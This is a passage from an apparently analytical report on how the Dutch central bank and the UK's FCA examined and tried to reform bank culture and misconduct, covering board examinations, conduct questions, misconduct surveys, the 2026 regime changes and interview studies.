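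Next they collect evidence in five ways:

- They read the papers behind the chosen decision, including the minutes of board meetings.
- Board members assess their own board in writing. Some have sent a curriculum vitae instead, or a letter explaining that they did not understand the questions. DNB generally insists on an answer.
- Examiners interview members of both boards and other staff, sometimes including people from the control functions.
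- In some examinations, employees at all levels answer a survey with statements much like the BSB's, such as whether leaders live up to the firm's core values.
- Two examiners sit in on a board meeting.

Interviews are the core of the method. Examiners prepare questions but depart from them when an answer suggests something new. They ask what a person actually did in the chosen decision, regardless of their formal role, and ask them to describe specific incidents. They also listen for telling words. Members of one board kept using the word "respect", so the examiners asked each of them what it meant. The examiners concluded that the members were still too polite to criticise one another plainly, and recorded this as a risk. A standard questionnaire would not have picked that up, but another examiner might have taken the same word as a sign of trust.

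At the board meeting the examiners watch who speaks and for how long, whom the chair calls on, and whether members debate decisions or simply approve them. They pay little attention to the subject under discussion. In one meeting the chief executive and the finance director whispered while the chair was speaking. The chief executive sat at arm's length from the table with his arms folded, and another member kept looking out of the window. The examiners suspected distrust, and afterwards every member of the board admitted to it.

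People may behave better when a supervisor is in the room. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, told a Dutch magazine that he had wondered about this, but that the meeting became normal within a few minutes. DNB accepts that a single meeting cannot support major conclusions. Examiners usually observe a meeting late in the examination, to strengthen an impression they already have. This carries a risk, because an examiner who expects distrust is more likely to notice possible signs of it, such as folded arms.

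### How the team reaches a verdict

Each interviewer first sorts their own findings, and then the team compares them. The team accepts a pattern only if several methods support it. If interviewees describe a chief executive who tolerates no dissent, for example, the minutes or the observed meeting should show something similar. The team then presents its findings to colleagues who took no part in the examination, some of them from the Authority for the Financial Markets, the Dutch conduct regulator. These colleagues question the evidence and reasoning, and do so again once the team has reached a verdict.

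This protects well against the prejudices of a single examiner, but less well against an error that the whole team shares, because the colleagues hear the evidence as the team has arranged it. The self-assessments, interviews and board meeting also depend largely on the same small group of people. DNB stresses that its examinations are not scientific research.

The verdict takes the form of a colour, which determines how hard DNB pushes.

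| Colour | When behaviour must change | How DNB responds |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Soon | Formal action, clear limits and, if necessary, force |
| Orange | In the medium term | Dialogue about the risks and about what it expects |
| Green | No change needed in the medium term | Praise, and agreements to keep up the good work |

The colour depends partly on how the board reacts. DNB gives a red rating when a board does not recognise its own risky behaviour and cannot question its beliefs. This makes some sense, since people who see no problem are unlikely to solve it. But a board might also reject a finding because the finding is wrong, and to an outsider it would look much like a board with a blind spot. Firms often acknowledge DNB's findings, which DNB takes as a sign that it has identified the essential issues. If DNB treats agreement as confirmation and counts disagreement against the board,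 it cannot use the board's reaction to check whether a finding was right.

### From finding to remedy

The handbook illustrates the findings of such examinations with the case of a small financial institution, part of a larger group, that had been making serious losses. Its investment strategy banned a certain class of shares because of heavy past losses, yet the board approved a proposal that included them. The board brought in the risk and compliance officers too late, so the risk analysis left out several major risks. The chief executive pushed the proposal through and obstructed further questions. Nobody discussed the previous year's disastrous results, and people seemed to assume that the parent company would help if things went wrong. The institution lost a substantial part of its capital.

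DNB concluded that the board had started looking for solutions before it had established the facts, because the process was badly organised and nobody held the chief executive in check. For weaknesses of this kind, DNB recommends that the board involve the control functions earlier and compare several options before choosing one. The board can also give one member the task of arguing against a proposal, and rotate the role so that nobody becomes the permanent critic. The chair should invite dissent, and members need to feel they can speak up without punishment or ridicule.

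The examiners convincingly explained how a board came to ignore its own rule, but they reconstructed the decision after the money was lost and did not predict it. The loss reduced the institution's own capital, and DNB's account does not suggest that anybody broke the law or deceived a customer, so the case bears more on prudential risk than on misconduct.

DNB prefers to deliver its findings in conversation as well as in a confidential report. It believes people change more often when they see and feel a problem for themselves than when they read an analysis of it. At one institution, the examiners told senior managers that they were good at giving messages but poor at listening to the replies. The managers rejected the criticism and complained. When the examiners returned a few weeks later, the same managers admitted the difficulty in front of a larger group and asked for help.

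In follow-up meetings or examinations, DNB asks whether the firm has made an effort and whether it has worked. By 2015 some firms had changed the membership of their boards, and others had revised their strategies or given risk and compliance a larger role in decisions. DNB concluded that in most cases decisions had improved and risks had fallen. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion, because DNB keeps its reports confidential and removes names from published examples. It thinks firms would otherwise trust it less. An independent consultancy found that board members at nine institutions, along with experts and officials, mostly thought well of the method, but their approval is not evidence that DNB's judgments were correct.

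### Two banks over several years

The 2023 review covers repeated examinations of two banks, which DNB calls Bank A and Bank B, so it comes closer to showing what happens after DNB makes its recommendations. Both banks had gone through years of changes in structure, strategy and leadership, and had problems with the integrity of customers.

At first the examiners observed similar problems at both banks. Managers pushed for quick results and believed the causes of their problems lay outside their control. Some teams did not feel safe enough to make mistakes and learn from them. Senior people communicated to persuade, which left little room for feedback, and change programmes piled up unfinished. DNB advised both banks to have senior managers set a better example and encourage feedback from staff. It also told them to investigate the causes of a problem before trying to fix it, and to let employees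 discuss among themselves what each reorganisation demanded of them.

Bank A then worked on the atmosphere in its teams and held sessions in which its boards examined their own part in problems. Under pressure from workloads and targets, it still tended to act before it understood what was wrong. Its people felt misunderstood by the outside world, DNB in particular. Bank B became more aware of the harm hasty fixes did, and its board increasingly set an example. But the bank still treated change as something a manager can plan from beginning to end. It made little room for talking about how people worked together, and frustration and tension continued.

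These accounts of partial change are believable, but they do not establish that the examinations caused it. Both banks were also under pressure from elsewhere, and DNB had no similar, unexamined banks to compare them with. The review also measures only progress in behaviour. It does not report whether the problems with customer integrity became rarer, which would have been more useful to anyone interested in misconduct.

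### The 2023 review of 19 banks

The wider review covers examinations from 2015 onwards at 19 banks with headquarters in the euro area, nine of them outside the Netherlands. The banks served consumers, companies or both. Existing concerns prompted most of the examinations.

DNB found that boards paid more systematic attention to behaviour than they had between 2010 and 2015. Some banks had set up departments to monitor their own culture. Boards prepared decisions better, shared information sooner and more often recorded the opinions of the control functions. Other habits had changed less, according to DNB's rough counts.

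| What DNB found | Share of the 19 banks |
|---|---|
| Deliberate efforts to improve decision-making | Most |
| Employees see senior management as role models | About half |
| Senior management works actively on group dynamics | Slightly under half |
| A strong urge to fix problems quickly | Most |
| Control functions and others with a stake not involved enough | About half |
| An overly positive view of the bank's own risk culture | Half |
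| Little sense of connection among senior managers | Over half |
| Difficulty in handling disagreement at the top | Almost a third |

DNB thinks the urge to act quickly causes many of the other problems. A board in a hurry treats symptoms, and the problem returns. At many of these banks, senior managers expected staff to solve problems themselves and regarded anyone who brought them a problem as incompetent. Employees therefore kept quiet, reports to the top were too optimistic, and managers corrected mistakes late. This mechanism is plausible and would apply to misconduct as well as ordinary errors. It also matches the BSB's finding that staff often stay silent because they expect nothing good to come of speaking up.

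The review also casts doubt on replacing people as a remedy. When directors fell out, supervisory boards tended to step in late and remove one or two of them. In most cases the trouble came back, because the remaining directors had not examined their own part in it.

Roughly half the banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and at these banks the control functions and the supervisory board had even less room to challenge decisions than elsewhere. At one of them, senior managers thought they were "invincible" at managing risk and saw little point in looking for improvements. If this holds more generally, a bank's high opinion of itself might be a warning sign, and when a survey asks people to rate their own bank, some of the highest scores could go to banks where decisions are hard to challenge.

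The evidence for this is thin, however. Half of 19 is nine or ten banks, and DNB does not report how much weaker challenge was among them. The two judgements also overlap. Examiners called a bank's view of its risk culture too positive when practice fell short of it, and one shortcoming they had in mind was involving risk and compliance staff too late for them to have any influence. Banks picked out partly for weak challenge would then be bound to show weak challenge. A fairer test would have recorded each bank's view of its risk culture first, then had someone else assess challenge without knowing that view.

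The improvement since 2015 is also hard to measure. DNB tailors each examination to the firm, whereas the BSB asks standard questions, and DNB warns that its approach allows only limited comparisons between firms. DNB also acknowledges in the review that it may have encouraged the haste it criticises by asking detailed questions and demanding particular measures.

### The Integrity Climate instrument

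Most of DNB's early examinations concerned how well boards worked and whether firms could carry out large changes. Between 2014 and 2017, DNB developed several versions of an instrument aimed directly at misconduct, called Integrity Climate. It based the instrument largely on the doctoral research of Wieke Scholten, then a behaviour expert at DNB, who also studied one bank's misconduct files. As Nuijts explains, Scholten started from the view that misconduct results less from individual "bad apples" than from the social setting in which people work.

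The instrument asked three sets of questions:

- What beliefs do the directors hold, how do these shape the firm's targets, and are the targets realistic?
- How much dissent is there, and do leaders, unwritten norms and a sense of safety encourage it or suppress it?
- How does the firm deal with mistakes? Does it learn from honest ones and respond to unacceptable behaviour in proportion to its seriousness?

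The questions rest on an account of how misconduct develops. A firm comes under pressure from competitors, shareholders or a weakening balance sheet, and its leaders respond with ambitious short-term targets. If nobody can object, the targets stand. Staff look to their colleagues to see what is acceptable, and conduct that would shock an outsider may in time seem normal to them. Firms can make this worse by punishing honest errors, because people then hide their mistakes and misconduct stays hidden too. Letting real wrongdoing pass without consequences can also make it worse, because other staff learn that it is allowed.

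Examiners answered the questions using the same mix of documents, surveys, interviews, self-assessments and observation as in their other work. They also examined pay and the position of risk management because these, like culture, can cause misconduct. Of everything DNB developed, this instrument was the most closely related to predicting misconduct.

Nuijts describes the research behind the instrument but reports no test of whether firms with poor results later had more misconduct than firms with good ones. DNB and other supervisors reviewed published analyses of misconduct cases, inside and outside finance, and drew up a long list of contributing factors. This is a reasonable way to decide what to ask, but like other root-cause analyses, it leaves out the firms where nothing went wrong. The instrument did not disappear after 2017. The 2023 review lists integrity climate among the subjects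 DNB had examined at the same banks over the years, though it gives no separate results for it.

### Adoption in Europe and beyond

The European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors jointly supervise large euro-area banks through the Single Supervisory Mechanism. From September 2015 to November 2017 Nuijts chaired a task force within the mechanism on whether this supervision should cover behaviour and culture. The task force developed methods for examining board effectiveness and the capacity for change, and tried them at banks in five countries. In October 2017 the mechanism approved a proposal to include both in European supervision. The proposal did not include Integrity Climate, so Europe adopted only the part of DNB's work concerned with how well banks are run. The ECB now also has its own guidance on governance and risk culture.

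The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 countries and other financial centres, also took up the question of misconduct. DNB led the work on culture for two of the board's reports on the subject. The second, in April 2018, advised supervisors to set up programmes that focus on culture, and firms to use a broad range of information to identify the cultural causes of misconduct. The advice has no legal force. DNB also helped supervisors in Canada, Australia, the United States, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to develop their own approaches.

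From November 2017, the Dutch central bank (DNB) helped the Irish central bank examine five retail banks after the tracker mortgage scandal. Irish banks had denied many customers a favourable mortgage rate, at great cost to some of them. The Irish central bank first pressed and later forced the banks to identify and compensate those customers, and the finance minister then ordered a report on the culture of the country's retail banks. By the time the examination team started work, the scandal was on the front pages every week. The team combined DNB's questions about leadership, group dynamics and decisions with the Irish supervisor's own framework for protecting customers.

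## The Financial Conduct Authority's questions, roundtables and misconduct data

The FCA's supervisors asked banks to explain how they kept their own conduct in order, and let each bank find its own answer. In 2019 they discussed the same subjects with staff below senior management, and in 2024 the FCA collected counts of bullying, harassment and similar incidents from about a thousand firms. It has never published a culture score for any of these firms, and it did not survey bank staff every year, as the BSB did, or send psychologists into board meetings, as DNB does.

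### The five conduct questions

The questions come from the FCA's supervision of wholesale banks, which trade in financial markets and serve companies and large investors. The programme began in 2015 and spread to other wholesale firms from 2017, according to the FCA's *5 Conduct Questions Programme*. In shortened form, the FCA asked each bank:

1. What do you do to find the conduct risks in your business before they cause harm?
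2. How do you encourage people in every part of the bank, including support staff, to feel responsible for conduct?
3. What support do you give people to improve the conduct of their part of the business?
4. How do the board and top executives oversee conduct, and how do they take it into account when they set strategy?
5. Does anything else the bank does undermine these efforts?

The FCA set no pass mark and accepted that there was no single right approach, but its feedback to the industry, *5 Conduct Questions* (2017), makes fairly clear what an adequate answer contained.

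To answer the first question, a bank needed its own definition of conduct risk. Its business units then reviewed their work from end to end, sometimes one trading desk at a time, to find where it could harm a client or distort a market. Most banks combined this with a central list of known risks. The FCA also wanted them to check whether a risk found in one business existed in others, and to include the support functions, where most had made less progress.

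In answer to the second question, banks often described publicity, such as posters, screensavers, videos from chief executives and, in one case, a "Conduct Week". One bank sent staff to the Old Bailey to watch part of a Libor trial. Banks with more substantial answers tied conduct to objectives, pay and promotion. After an incident, some banks also examined the role of supervisors and of bystanders who had kept quiet.

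On support, one bank found that its supervisors had missed some trading incidents and had lacked the information to spot them, so it focused on improving that information. Banks that held small training sessions with experienced practitioners thought these worked much better than online courses, which staff could quickly click through.

Many boards received a regular report on conduct, which covered the first half of the fourth question. The second half, about strategy, is harder to answer with a report. One bank decided that its target for the year was too ambitious and might put staff under pressure, so it revised the target and told staff it no longer expected them to meet the original. DNB used its Integrity Climate instrument to look for the same danger.

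Most banks answered the fifth question narrowly, discussing pay, appraisals and promotion. The FCA wanted them to consider restructuring, underinvestment in controls and the behaviour of difficult clients as well, but only a few had.

### How supervisors used the answers

From 2016 supervisors held an annual conduct meeting with senior executives at each of the largest banks. They concentrated on the first question that year and planned to take up the second next. The FCA gave each bank some feedback in confidence and published anonymised reports so that other banks could copy what seemed to work.

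In one example of good practice, a bank trained its staff to escalate problems and then planted a fake "rogue trade" to see whether they would. The organisers told each person who escalated it, in confidence, that it was a test and asked them to pass it to the next level. Afterwards the bank described the exercise to its staff. The test could show what people do when they come across a suspicious trade, which a policy document or an opinion survey cannot. The bank could also have scored the test by recording who passed the trade on and how quickly, but the FCA gave no results.

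The poor practice was to have the compliance department lead the search for conduct risks. Some banks did this, and they tended to make less progress or had to repeat the exercise. The FCA later warned banks against relying on old lists compiled by people who did not know the business well enough.

Most banks had also built dashboards for the heads of trading desks from records they already kept. These covered late trades, breaches of trading limits, missed training, customer complaints, excessive hours and even lateness for work. They are called unobtrusive indicators because they may reveal something about culture without anyone asking the staff. The FCA warned that employees change their behaviour once they know what the bank is measuring, so a bank that never updates its indicators may be falsely reassured by them. After an incident, some banks checked whether their indicators would have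 detected the problem. This check is useful but leaves out the desks where nothing went wrong.

In these reports, "effective" usually means that the bank running the programme believed it worked. The FCA acknowledged in 2017 that it was too early to tell how well the programmes worked. After three years of hearing from chairs, chief executives and heads of business, it wanted to know whether the programmes had reached the staff below them.

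### The 2019 roundtables

In 2019 the FCA invited ten employees from each of 18 wholesale banks to its offices, one bank at a time. They were mostly "vice presidents", a middle rank in banking, with about ten years in the industry and at least two at their current firm. They came from both the business and the support functions. Each group filled in a short anonymous questionnaire and then talked with the FCA for 90 minutes. The FCA published the results in *Messages from the Engine Room* (2020), "engine room" being its nickname for this layer of staff.

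In the questionnaire, more than 95 per cent of respondents rated their own ability to identify conduct risk as high or very high. In discussion, most could name one or two risks, such as conflicts of interest or inside information, but many could name no more. Traders and staff at a few firms did better. Some people in IT and control functions thought that conduct risk had nothing to do with them because they never met a client. Only a handful of the roughly 180 participants had ever helped to identify the risks in their own unit, although the first conduct question was meant to encourage this.

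Similarly, when the FCA asked about corporate purpose, about 90 per cent said their firm's purpose was clear. But many could not explain it, and some recited another firm's purpose without noticing.

The mismatch is a good reason to distrust questionnaires in which people rate their own knowledge, a problem the BSB had also met. Answers about managers or fear of reprisal are not necessarily as inflated, because people do not flatter themselves by answering those questions favourably.

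The FCA could also compare what banks said about pay with what their staff said. It asked 18 large wholesale banks, most of which also took part in the roundtables, how many people had gained or lost at least 10 per cent of their pay because of their conduct. Among 55,004 staff, the banks reported increases for 5,287 (9.6 per cent) and cuts for 750 (1.4 per cent). The share with increases fell to about 5 per cent once the FCA allowed for growth in the bonus pool, and the FCA thought some firms had counted very liberally. At least five banks made pay decisions case by case, whatever their official process.

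Staff described a different system, in which good conduct might earn a gift voucher or public thanks, while bad conduct could have immediate and sometimes dire consequences. Only a few expected good conduct to raise their annual pay. Most did not want bonuses for good behaviour, which they thought would be hard to calibrate. They were more troubled by promotions for colleagues who behaved badly. In the questionnaire, 78 per cent thought their bank assessed their conduct adequately, but only 55 per cent thought the effect of their conduct on their pay was fair.

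Forty-four per cent felt strongly that staff at all levels could always raise concerns. Everyone knew about the official whistleblowing channels, but few had used them, and many regarded them as a "nuclear" option. People found everyday disagreements harder to raise than serious misbehaviour, especially borderline cases or decisions that involved another department. Whether people spoke up depended almost entirely on their line manager. A formal channel does little for someone who is unsure whether a problem is serious enough to use it, and an unsympathetic manager could silence that person before anyone else heard the concern.

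These findings are more informative than the banks' own reports, partly because the FCA could ask follow-up questions. But ten people cannot represent a large bank, and they spoke in front of colleagues and their employer's regulator, which may have made them cautious. The FCA also kept the results anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare them with later misconduct.

### Why the FCA prescribed no single culture

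The FCA's discussion paper *Transforming Culture in Financial Services* (2018) explained the regulator's thinking and collected 28 essays by bankers, academics and other regulators. It defined culture as the habitual behaviours and mindsets that characterise an organisation. The FCA looked at four things that it believed shaped these: the firm's purpose, its leadership, how it rewards and manages people, and its governance. It did not try to assess the behaviours and mindsets directly. The FCA set minimum standards of behaviour for individuals but declined to say what any firm's culture should be, because firms differ and, in its view, ought to.

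Jonathan Davidson, then one of the FCA's directors of supervision, also said in its announcement that culture "may not be easily measurable but it is manageable". This is reasonable advice for a chief executive, who can stop promoting bullies without a survey, but less satisfactory for a supervisor, who needs some way to tell whether the firm has improved. The four drivers do not provide one, because a bank can have an admirable statement of purpose that its staff cannot recall, as the FCA found a year later.

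The essayists disagreed about measuring culture. Tom Reader of the London School of Economics supported it but warned that surveys can miss wrongdoing that staff have come to see as normal. Allen Zimbler, a former executive at the bank Investec, thought that numbers capture only a small, visible part of culture and give false reassurance. He wanted regulators to question people to find out whether they understand their firm's values and live by them. The FCA did something similar, though answers to open questions are hard to compare between banks or over time.

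### The review that the FCA dropped

In its business plan for 2015/16, the FCA promised to review whether culture-change programmes at retail and wholesale banks were encouraging the right behaviour. News that it had abandoned the review caused an outcry, but the review was narrower than many critics assumed. According to the FCA's *Culture in banking*, it would have covered decisions about middle managers' pay, appraisal and promotion, and what happened when staff raised concerns. The FCA did not intend to assess culture across the sector or measure how it was changing.

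The FCA finished a first phase, gathering information from some banks, but on 19 October 2015 its acting chief executive decided not to begin the second. The FCA (2016) confirmed this in reply to a freedom of information request. In another reply, it said that it had consulted no outside body. Between 12 October and 11 November it told the BSB and the retail banks involved that it was rethinking its strategy on culture, but it made no public announcement. The Financial Times broke the story on 31 December, according to Allen & Overy's *It's no house of cards*. Three weeks later, members of Parliament criticised the FCA for its silence, as Central Banking's *FCA officials grilled on second comms backlash* (2016) reported.

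Some commentators suspected political pressure. The chancellor, George Osborne, had effectively sacked the FCA's tough previous chief executive, Martin Wheatley, six months earlier, and HSBC was considering moving its headquarters out of London, according to the BBC's *Banking culture inquiry shelved by regulator FCA*. Both the Treasury and the FCA denied that the Treasury was involved. The suspicion therefore rests on timing, which is weak evidence of political pressure.

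The FCA's own two reasons were that the BSB had begun similar work and that banks differed too much for general guidance on good and poor practice to be worth the effort. The first reason is sound, although banks were free to leave the BSB. The second is hard to reconcile with the general guidance the FCA published for wholesale banks in 2017, which listed features that made conduct programmes more or less effective.

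The banks that took part in the first phase received its findings, but the public got no report. A completed review might have produced evidence about promotions and about ignored complaints, two of the subjects on which staff were most critical in 2019, but it would not have given each bank a score to compare with its later record.

### Accountability for named individuals

The FCA's main lever over culture is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named people responsible for what happens in their part of a firm. It grew out of the recommendations of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards and has applied to banks since 2016. Most other financial firms joined later. Its three parts, as described in the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), cover different groups of staff:

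- The regulators must approve people in the most senior roles before they start work.
- Firms must certify every year that staff in other roles that could cause significant harm are "fit and proper", meaning honest and competent enough for the job.
- Almost all staff must follow basic conduct rules, which include acting with integrity.

Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing who is responsible for what. If traders on one desk mislead their clients, the map shows which senior manager was in charge of the desk, so that person cannot claim it was somebody else's area. The regulator can then ask whether the manager took reasonable steps to manage how people there behaved. The map was meant to remove the accountability firewall that the Parliamentary Commission had complained about. Pay rules issued at about the same time deferred part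 of senior managers' variable pay for at least seven years, so that the bank could withhold it if misconduct came to light.

The FCA reasoned that a firm's culture exists only through the actions of individuals, so changing it means influencing how individuals act. DNB starts from the group instead. The two views are compatible, since the threat of personal consequences may change how a manager runs a team before anyone loses a job. But the regime may also make senior managers wary of finding out too much, because a manager who commissions a frank culture survey creates a record of what they knew and has to act on it.

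There is little evidence that the regime improved culture. In 2018 the FCA could cite only informal reports from firms that clearer responsibilities had made their leaders more effective.

### The 2024 survey of non-financial misconduct

In February 2024 the FCA asked 1,028 wholesale firms how many incidents of non-financial misconduct they had recorded in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The FCA's definition, as given in Squire Patton Boggs' *After months of anticipation the FCA releases its guidance*, covers essentially any misconduct that is not clearly financial. Examples include bullying, sexual harassment, discrimination and violence. The FCA was interested in such behaviour partly for what it might reveal about a firm. It argued that people are unlikely to feel able to challenge decisions at a firm that tolerates sexual harassment, and that this tolerance also raises doubts about how the firm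 manages other risks.

Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes results of survey on non-financial misconduct* (2024) explains that firms had to answer because the FCA used its legal power to demand information. The response rate was 96 per cent, far higher than the BSB's, though firms answered from their own records and the FCA did not survey employees. The FCA's *Culture and non-financial misconduct survey findings* gives the size of each group of firms. The growth rates in the table come from A&O Shearman's *The FCA's non-financial misconduct survey*.

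| Type of firm | Firms that replied | Employees | Rise in recorded incidents, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale banks | 181 | 223,457 | 56% |
| London market insurers | 185 | 39,210 | 134% |
| London market insurance intermediaries | 357 | 49,150 | 176% |
| Wholesale brokers | 261 | 14,125 | 139% |
| **All** | **984** | **325,942** | **72%** |

Recorded incidents rose from 1,363 in 2021 to 2,347 in 2023 and totalled 5,380 over the three years, according to Birketts' *FCA publishes the findings from its non-financial misconduct survey*. Wholesale banks had the highest rate, an average of 6.2 incidents a year per 1,000 employees. An "incident" could be an allegation that the firm had not confirmed.

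Bullying and harassment made up 26 per cent of incidents and discrimination 23 per cent. Another 41 per cent fell into an "other" category, which included drunkenness, offensive language, data breaches, misuse of expenses and poor performance. The FCA accepted that some of these incidents were financial misconduct or ordinary personnel problems, so the total is a loose measure of the behaviour it was interested in.

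Firms depended heavily on people being willing to complain. Half of the incidents came to light through grievances or similar formal processes. Whistleblowing accounted for 32 per cent at wholesale banks but 6 per cent at insurance intermediaries. Monitoring of emails and phone calls, which firms use mainly to catch market abuse, found 10 per cent of incidents at brokers and 1 per cent at insurers and intermediaries. Firms could name more than one route for the same incident.

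Firms took disciplinary or other action in 43 per cent of cases. They did so in 73 per cent of cases of violence or intimidation, 64 per cent of sexual harassment cases, 35 per cent of bullying cases and 24 per cent of discrimination cases. Firms rejected 62 per cent of discrimination complaints after investigating them. About a fifth of sexual harassment incidents ended in dismissal. Firms rarely cut pay in response to incidents, even though the FCA had spent years encouraging banks to tie pay to conduct.

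At 38 per cent of firms, neither the board nor any of its committees received information about non-financial misconduct, although some of these firms may have been too small to have a board of their own.

### Why a high count is hard to interpret

A firm records an incident only if somebody misbehaves and somebody else reports or detects it. For example, 100 people at one bank might be bullied in a year, and 60 of them report it. At another bank of the same size, 200 people might be bullied but only 40 report it, because the others expect to be ignored or punished. The second bank would have twice as much bullying but a third fewer recorded incidents. The FCA warned that a high count may reflect a healthy habit of speaking up, and that a count of zero is not necessarily good news.

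The increase between 2021 and 2023 is ambiguous for the same reason. In the BSB's 2018 survey, 43 per cent of staff whose main concern was bullying had raised it. If that share had risen to 74 per cent while bullying stayed the same, recorded bullying would have risen by 72 per cent, as the FCA's total did. Pandemic restrictions also kept many people out of the office in 2021, which probably reduced both misbehaviour and the number of witnesses. The FCA had each firm's headcount only for February 2024, so the rise per employee looks steeper than it was at firms that had grown.

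Official counts probably miss most incidents. About 150 in every 1,000 respondents to the BSB's survey had raised a concern in the previous year, compared with about six recorded incidents for every 1,000 employees at wholesale banks. The figures are not directly comparable, because the BSB's covers different firms and includes concerns about customers and internal policies, and several people may have raised the same concern. Still, the gap is so large that many concerns must have been settled or dropped without entering the records that the FCA asked about.

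The significance of a zero also depends on the firm's size. Small firms averaged 9.1 incidents for every 1,000 employees over the three years. At that rate, a firm of 20 people would record one about every 16 years, so a zero over three years is uninformative. At the average rate for large firms, a firm with 250 employees would have recorded about four incidents, yet at least five large insurers recorded none. Those firms may have been unusually well behaved, but poor record-keeping or staff afraid to report incidents seem just as likely.

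The share of complaints that firms reject doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Wholesale banks rejected 45 per cent and insurance intermediaries 21 per cent. Bank staff may complain more readily and so bring more weak cases, or banks may be harder to convince. Comparing an anonymous survey of what staff had experienced with the number of formal reports would help to separate the amount of misconduct from the willingness to report it. The BSB's questions about raising concerns came close to this for its members.

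The FCA knows each firm's figures but will not publish them. It said that it would talk to firms that stood out from their peers. Only the FCA could compare the 2021–2023 counts with later harm to customers, and so test its belief that the two are connected. It has not mentioned any plan to repeat the survey, as A&O Shearman noted, so there is no series of results to follow.

### The rules in 2026 and the regime's reform

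Since 1 September 2026 the conduct rules have covered serious bullying, harassment and similar behaviour between colleagues at all the firms the regime regulates. The change extended this coverage to about 37,000 non-bank firms, according to CMS's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services*. It does not apply to earlier behaviour. The FCA issued its final guidance, *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* (2025), on 12 December 2025. The guidance explains when behaviour outside work can count against a person's fitness for a role (Linklaters, *FCA finalises non-financial misconduct guidance*). Managers have a duty to prevent harassment, and anyone who seriously harms a colleague for using the firm's whistleblowing procedures breaks the rules (ELA Briefing, 2026).

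While the FCA was widening the definition of misconduct, it was also cutting back the regime that enforces it. The first changes reduced paperwork, and most took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). On 22 October the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed abolishing certification altogether. About 139,000 people would no longer need an annual certificate, and the FCA expects the whole package to cut firms' yearly compliance costs of £434.5 million by about 53 per cent, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Firms would still have to employ honest and competent staff, and the conduct rules would remain.

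Larger firms would notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of getting their approval in advance. These posts include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). The people in them are among the best placed to challenge management. Lawyers have warned that the change could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. At the end of 2026 these were still proposals. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and many of the changes need Parliament to pass the Financial Services and Markets Bill. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force about six months later, according to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026).

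The reforms will also affect the data available for studying misconduct. Firms would no longer have to get references from previous employers for staff who used to need certification, and those references sometimes disclosed harassment or bullying. Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026) notes that the FCA also proposes to raise the threshold for reporting breaches of the conduct rules. That would reduce the number of reported breaches, while the September 2026 rule is likely to increase it, but neither effect would reflect a change in behaviour.

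## What bankers and supervisors said in interviews

Most of what outsiders know about the BSB's survey and DNB's examinations comes from the two bodies themselves. Three academic studies and one company's collection of supervisors' views add testimony from people who did this work, experienced it inside a firm, or advised the firms. Their accounts help to show whether boards acted on what they heard, whether people spoke candidly, and whether anyone stayed interested after the crisis had passed.

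### Who the interviewees were

For *Understanding Best Practice in Industry Self-Regulation*, Beunza and Rahanjam (2023) interviewed 15 BSB board members, executives at member firms, and current and former BSB staff in March and April 2023, when the BSB was about to close. The BSB arranged the interviews, and one interviewee said Beunza had earlier trained its team in a research method. The researchers asked which of the BSB's activities had worked best and which parts of bank culture had improved most, so they were looking for successes. They call their conclusions "merely indicative".

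The study of DNB was more independent. For *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019) interviewed 25 people: DNB staff, senior people at the firms it supervises, and lawyers, consultants and recruiters who advise those firms. They invited people widely, interviewed everyone who accepted, and let them choose what to focus on. DNB cooperated but refused to let its staff be quoted. Several bankers declined to take part, in one case after the bank's executive board discussed the request. *To catch a frisbee* (Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues, 2018) describes the same project in Dutch, so the two articles count as one body of evidence.

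Kokkinis and Keller (2026), in *Organisational culture in UK finance at a crossroads*, compared the culture of British firms with the "healthy" and "purposeful" culture that the FCA wants. Between July 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 29 people, mostly current or former senior managers at banks, insurers and investment firms. Nine had held jobs explicitly concerned with culture and might have been inclined to defend their employer's policy. Another 12 came from outside mainstream financial firms and tended to be more critical.

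The fourth collection, Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, is a draft report of views from current and former supervisors in several countries. Starling sells culture-analysis services, so it stands to gain if supervisors decide they need better tools. It has also worked for a supervisor. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision commissioned Starling's review of the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*. The draft arranges anonymous extracts by topic, and some are years older than others. One describes an Australian plan for 2021 as still to come, while another gives the current year as 2025. The collection offers a useful range of opinions, but readers cannot tell from it how common any of them is.

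### Whether boards acted on the findings

Beunza and Rahanjam's interviewees thought the employee survey was the most influential thing the BSB did, followed by its roundtables, where firms compared their practices in confidence. An executive at one member firm said the firm compared its survey results with the previous year's and with other banks', compared its divisions with one another, and checked the results against its own staff survey. If a division looked weak on honesty or responsiveness, human resources executives went to find out why.

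The BSB also sent boards a short annual questionnaire about their purpose and culture. One bank's answers left out a whole part of its business. When the BSB pointed this out, the bank agreed that it had work to do.

Interviewees saw the most progress in leadership, staff wellbeing, diversity and general awareness of culture. One said that reliability, responsiveness and the treatment of customers were about the same as in 2017. That is a disappointing result for the BSB, which was set up after the mis-selling of payment protection insurance. The same person cited the BSB's survey scores as evidence that leadership had improved, so the interview does not independently confirm the scores.

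Kokkinis and Keller heard a much less flattering account of leaders around the same time. A former chief executive of an insurance firm said that everyone often agreed to the boss's idea before anyone had thought it through. Independent directors, who are supposed to challenge executives, rarely did. A senior lawyer at a large bank described "rain makers" who bullied colleagues and kept their jobs because they brought in so much money.

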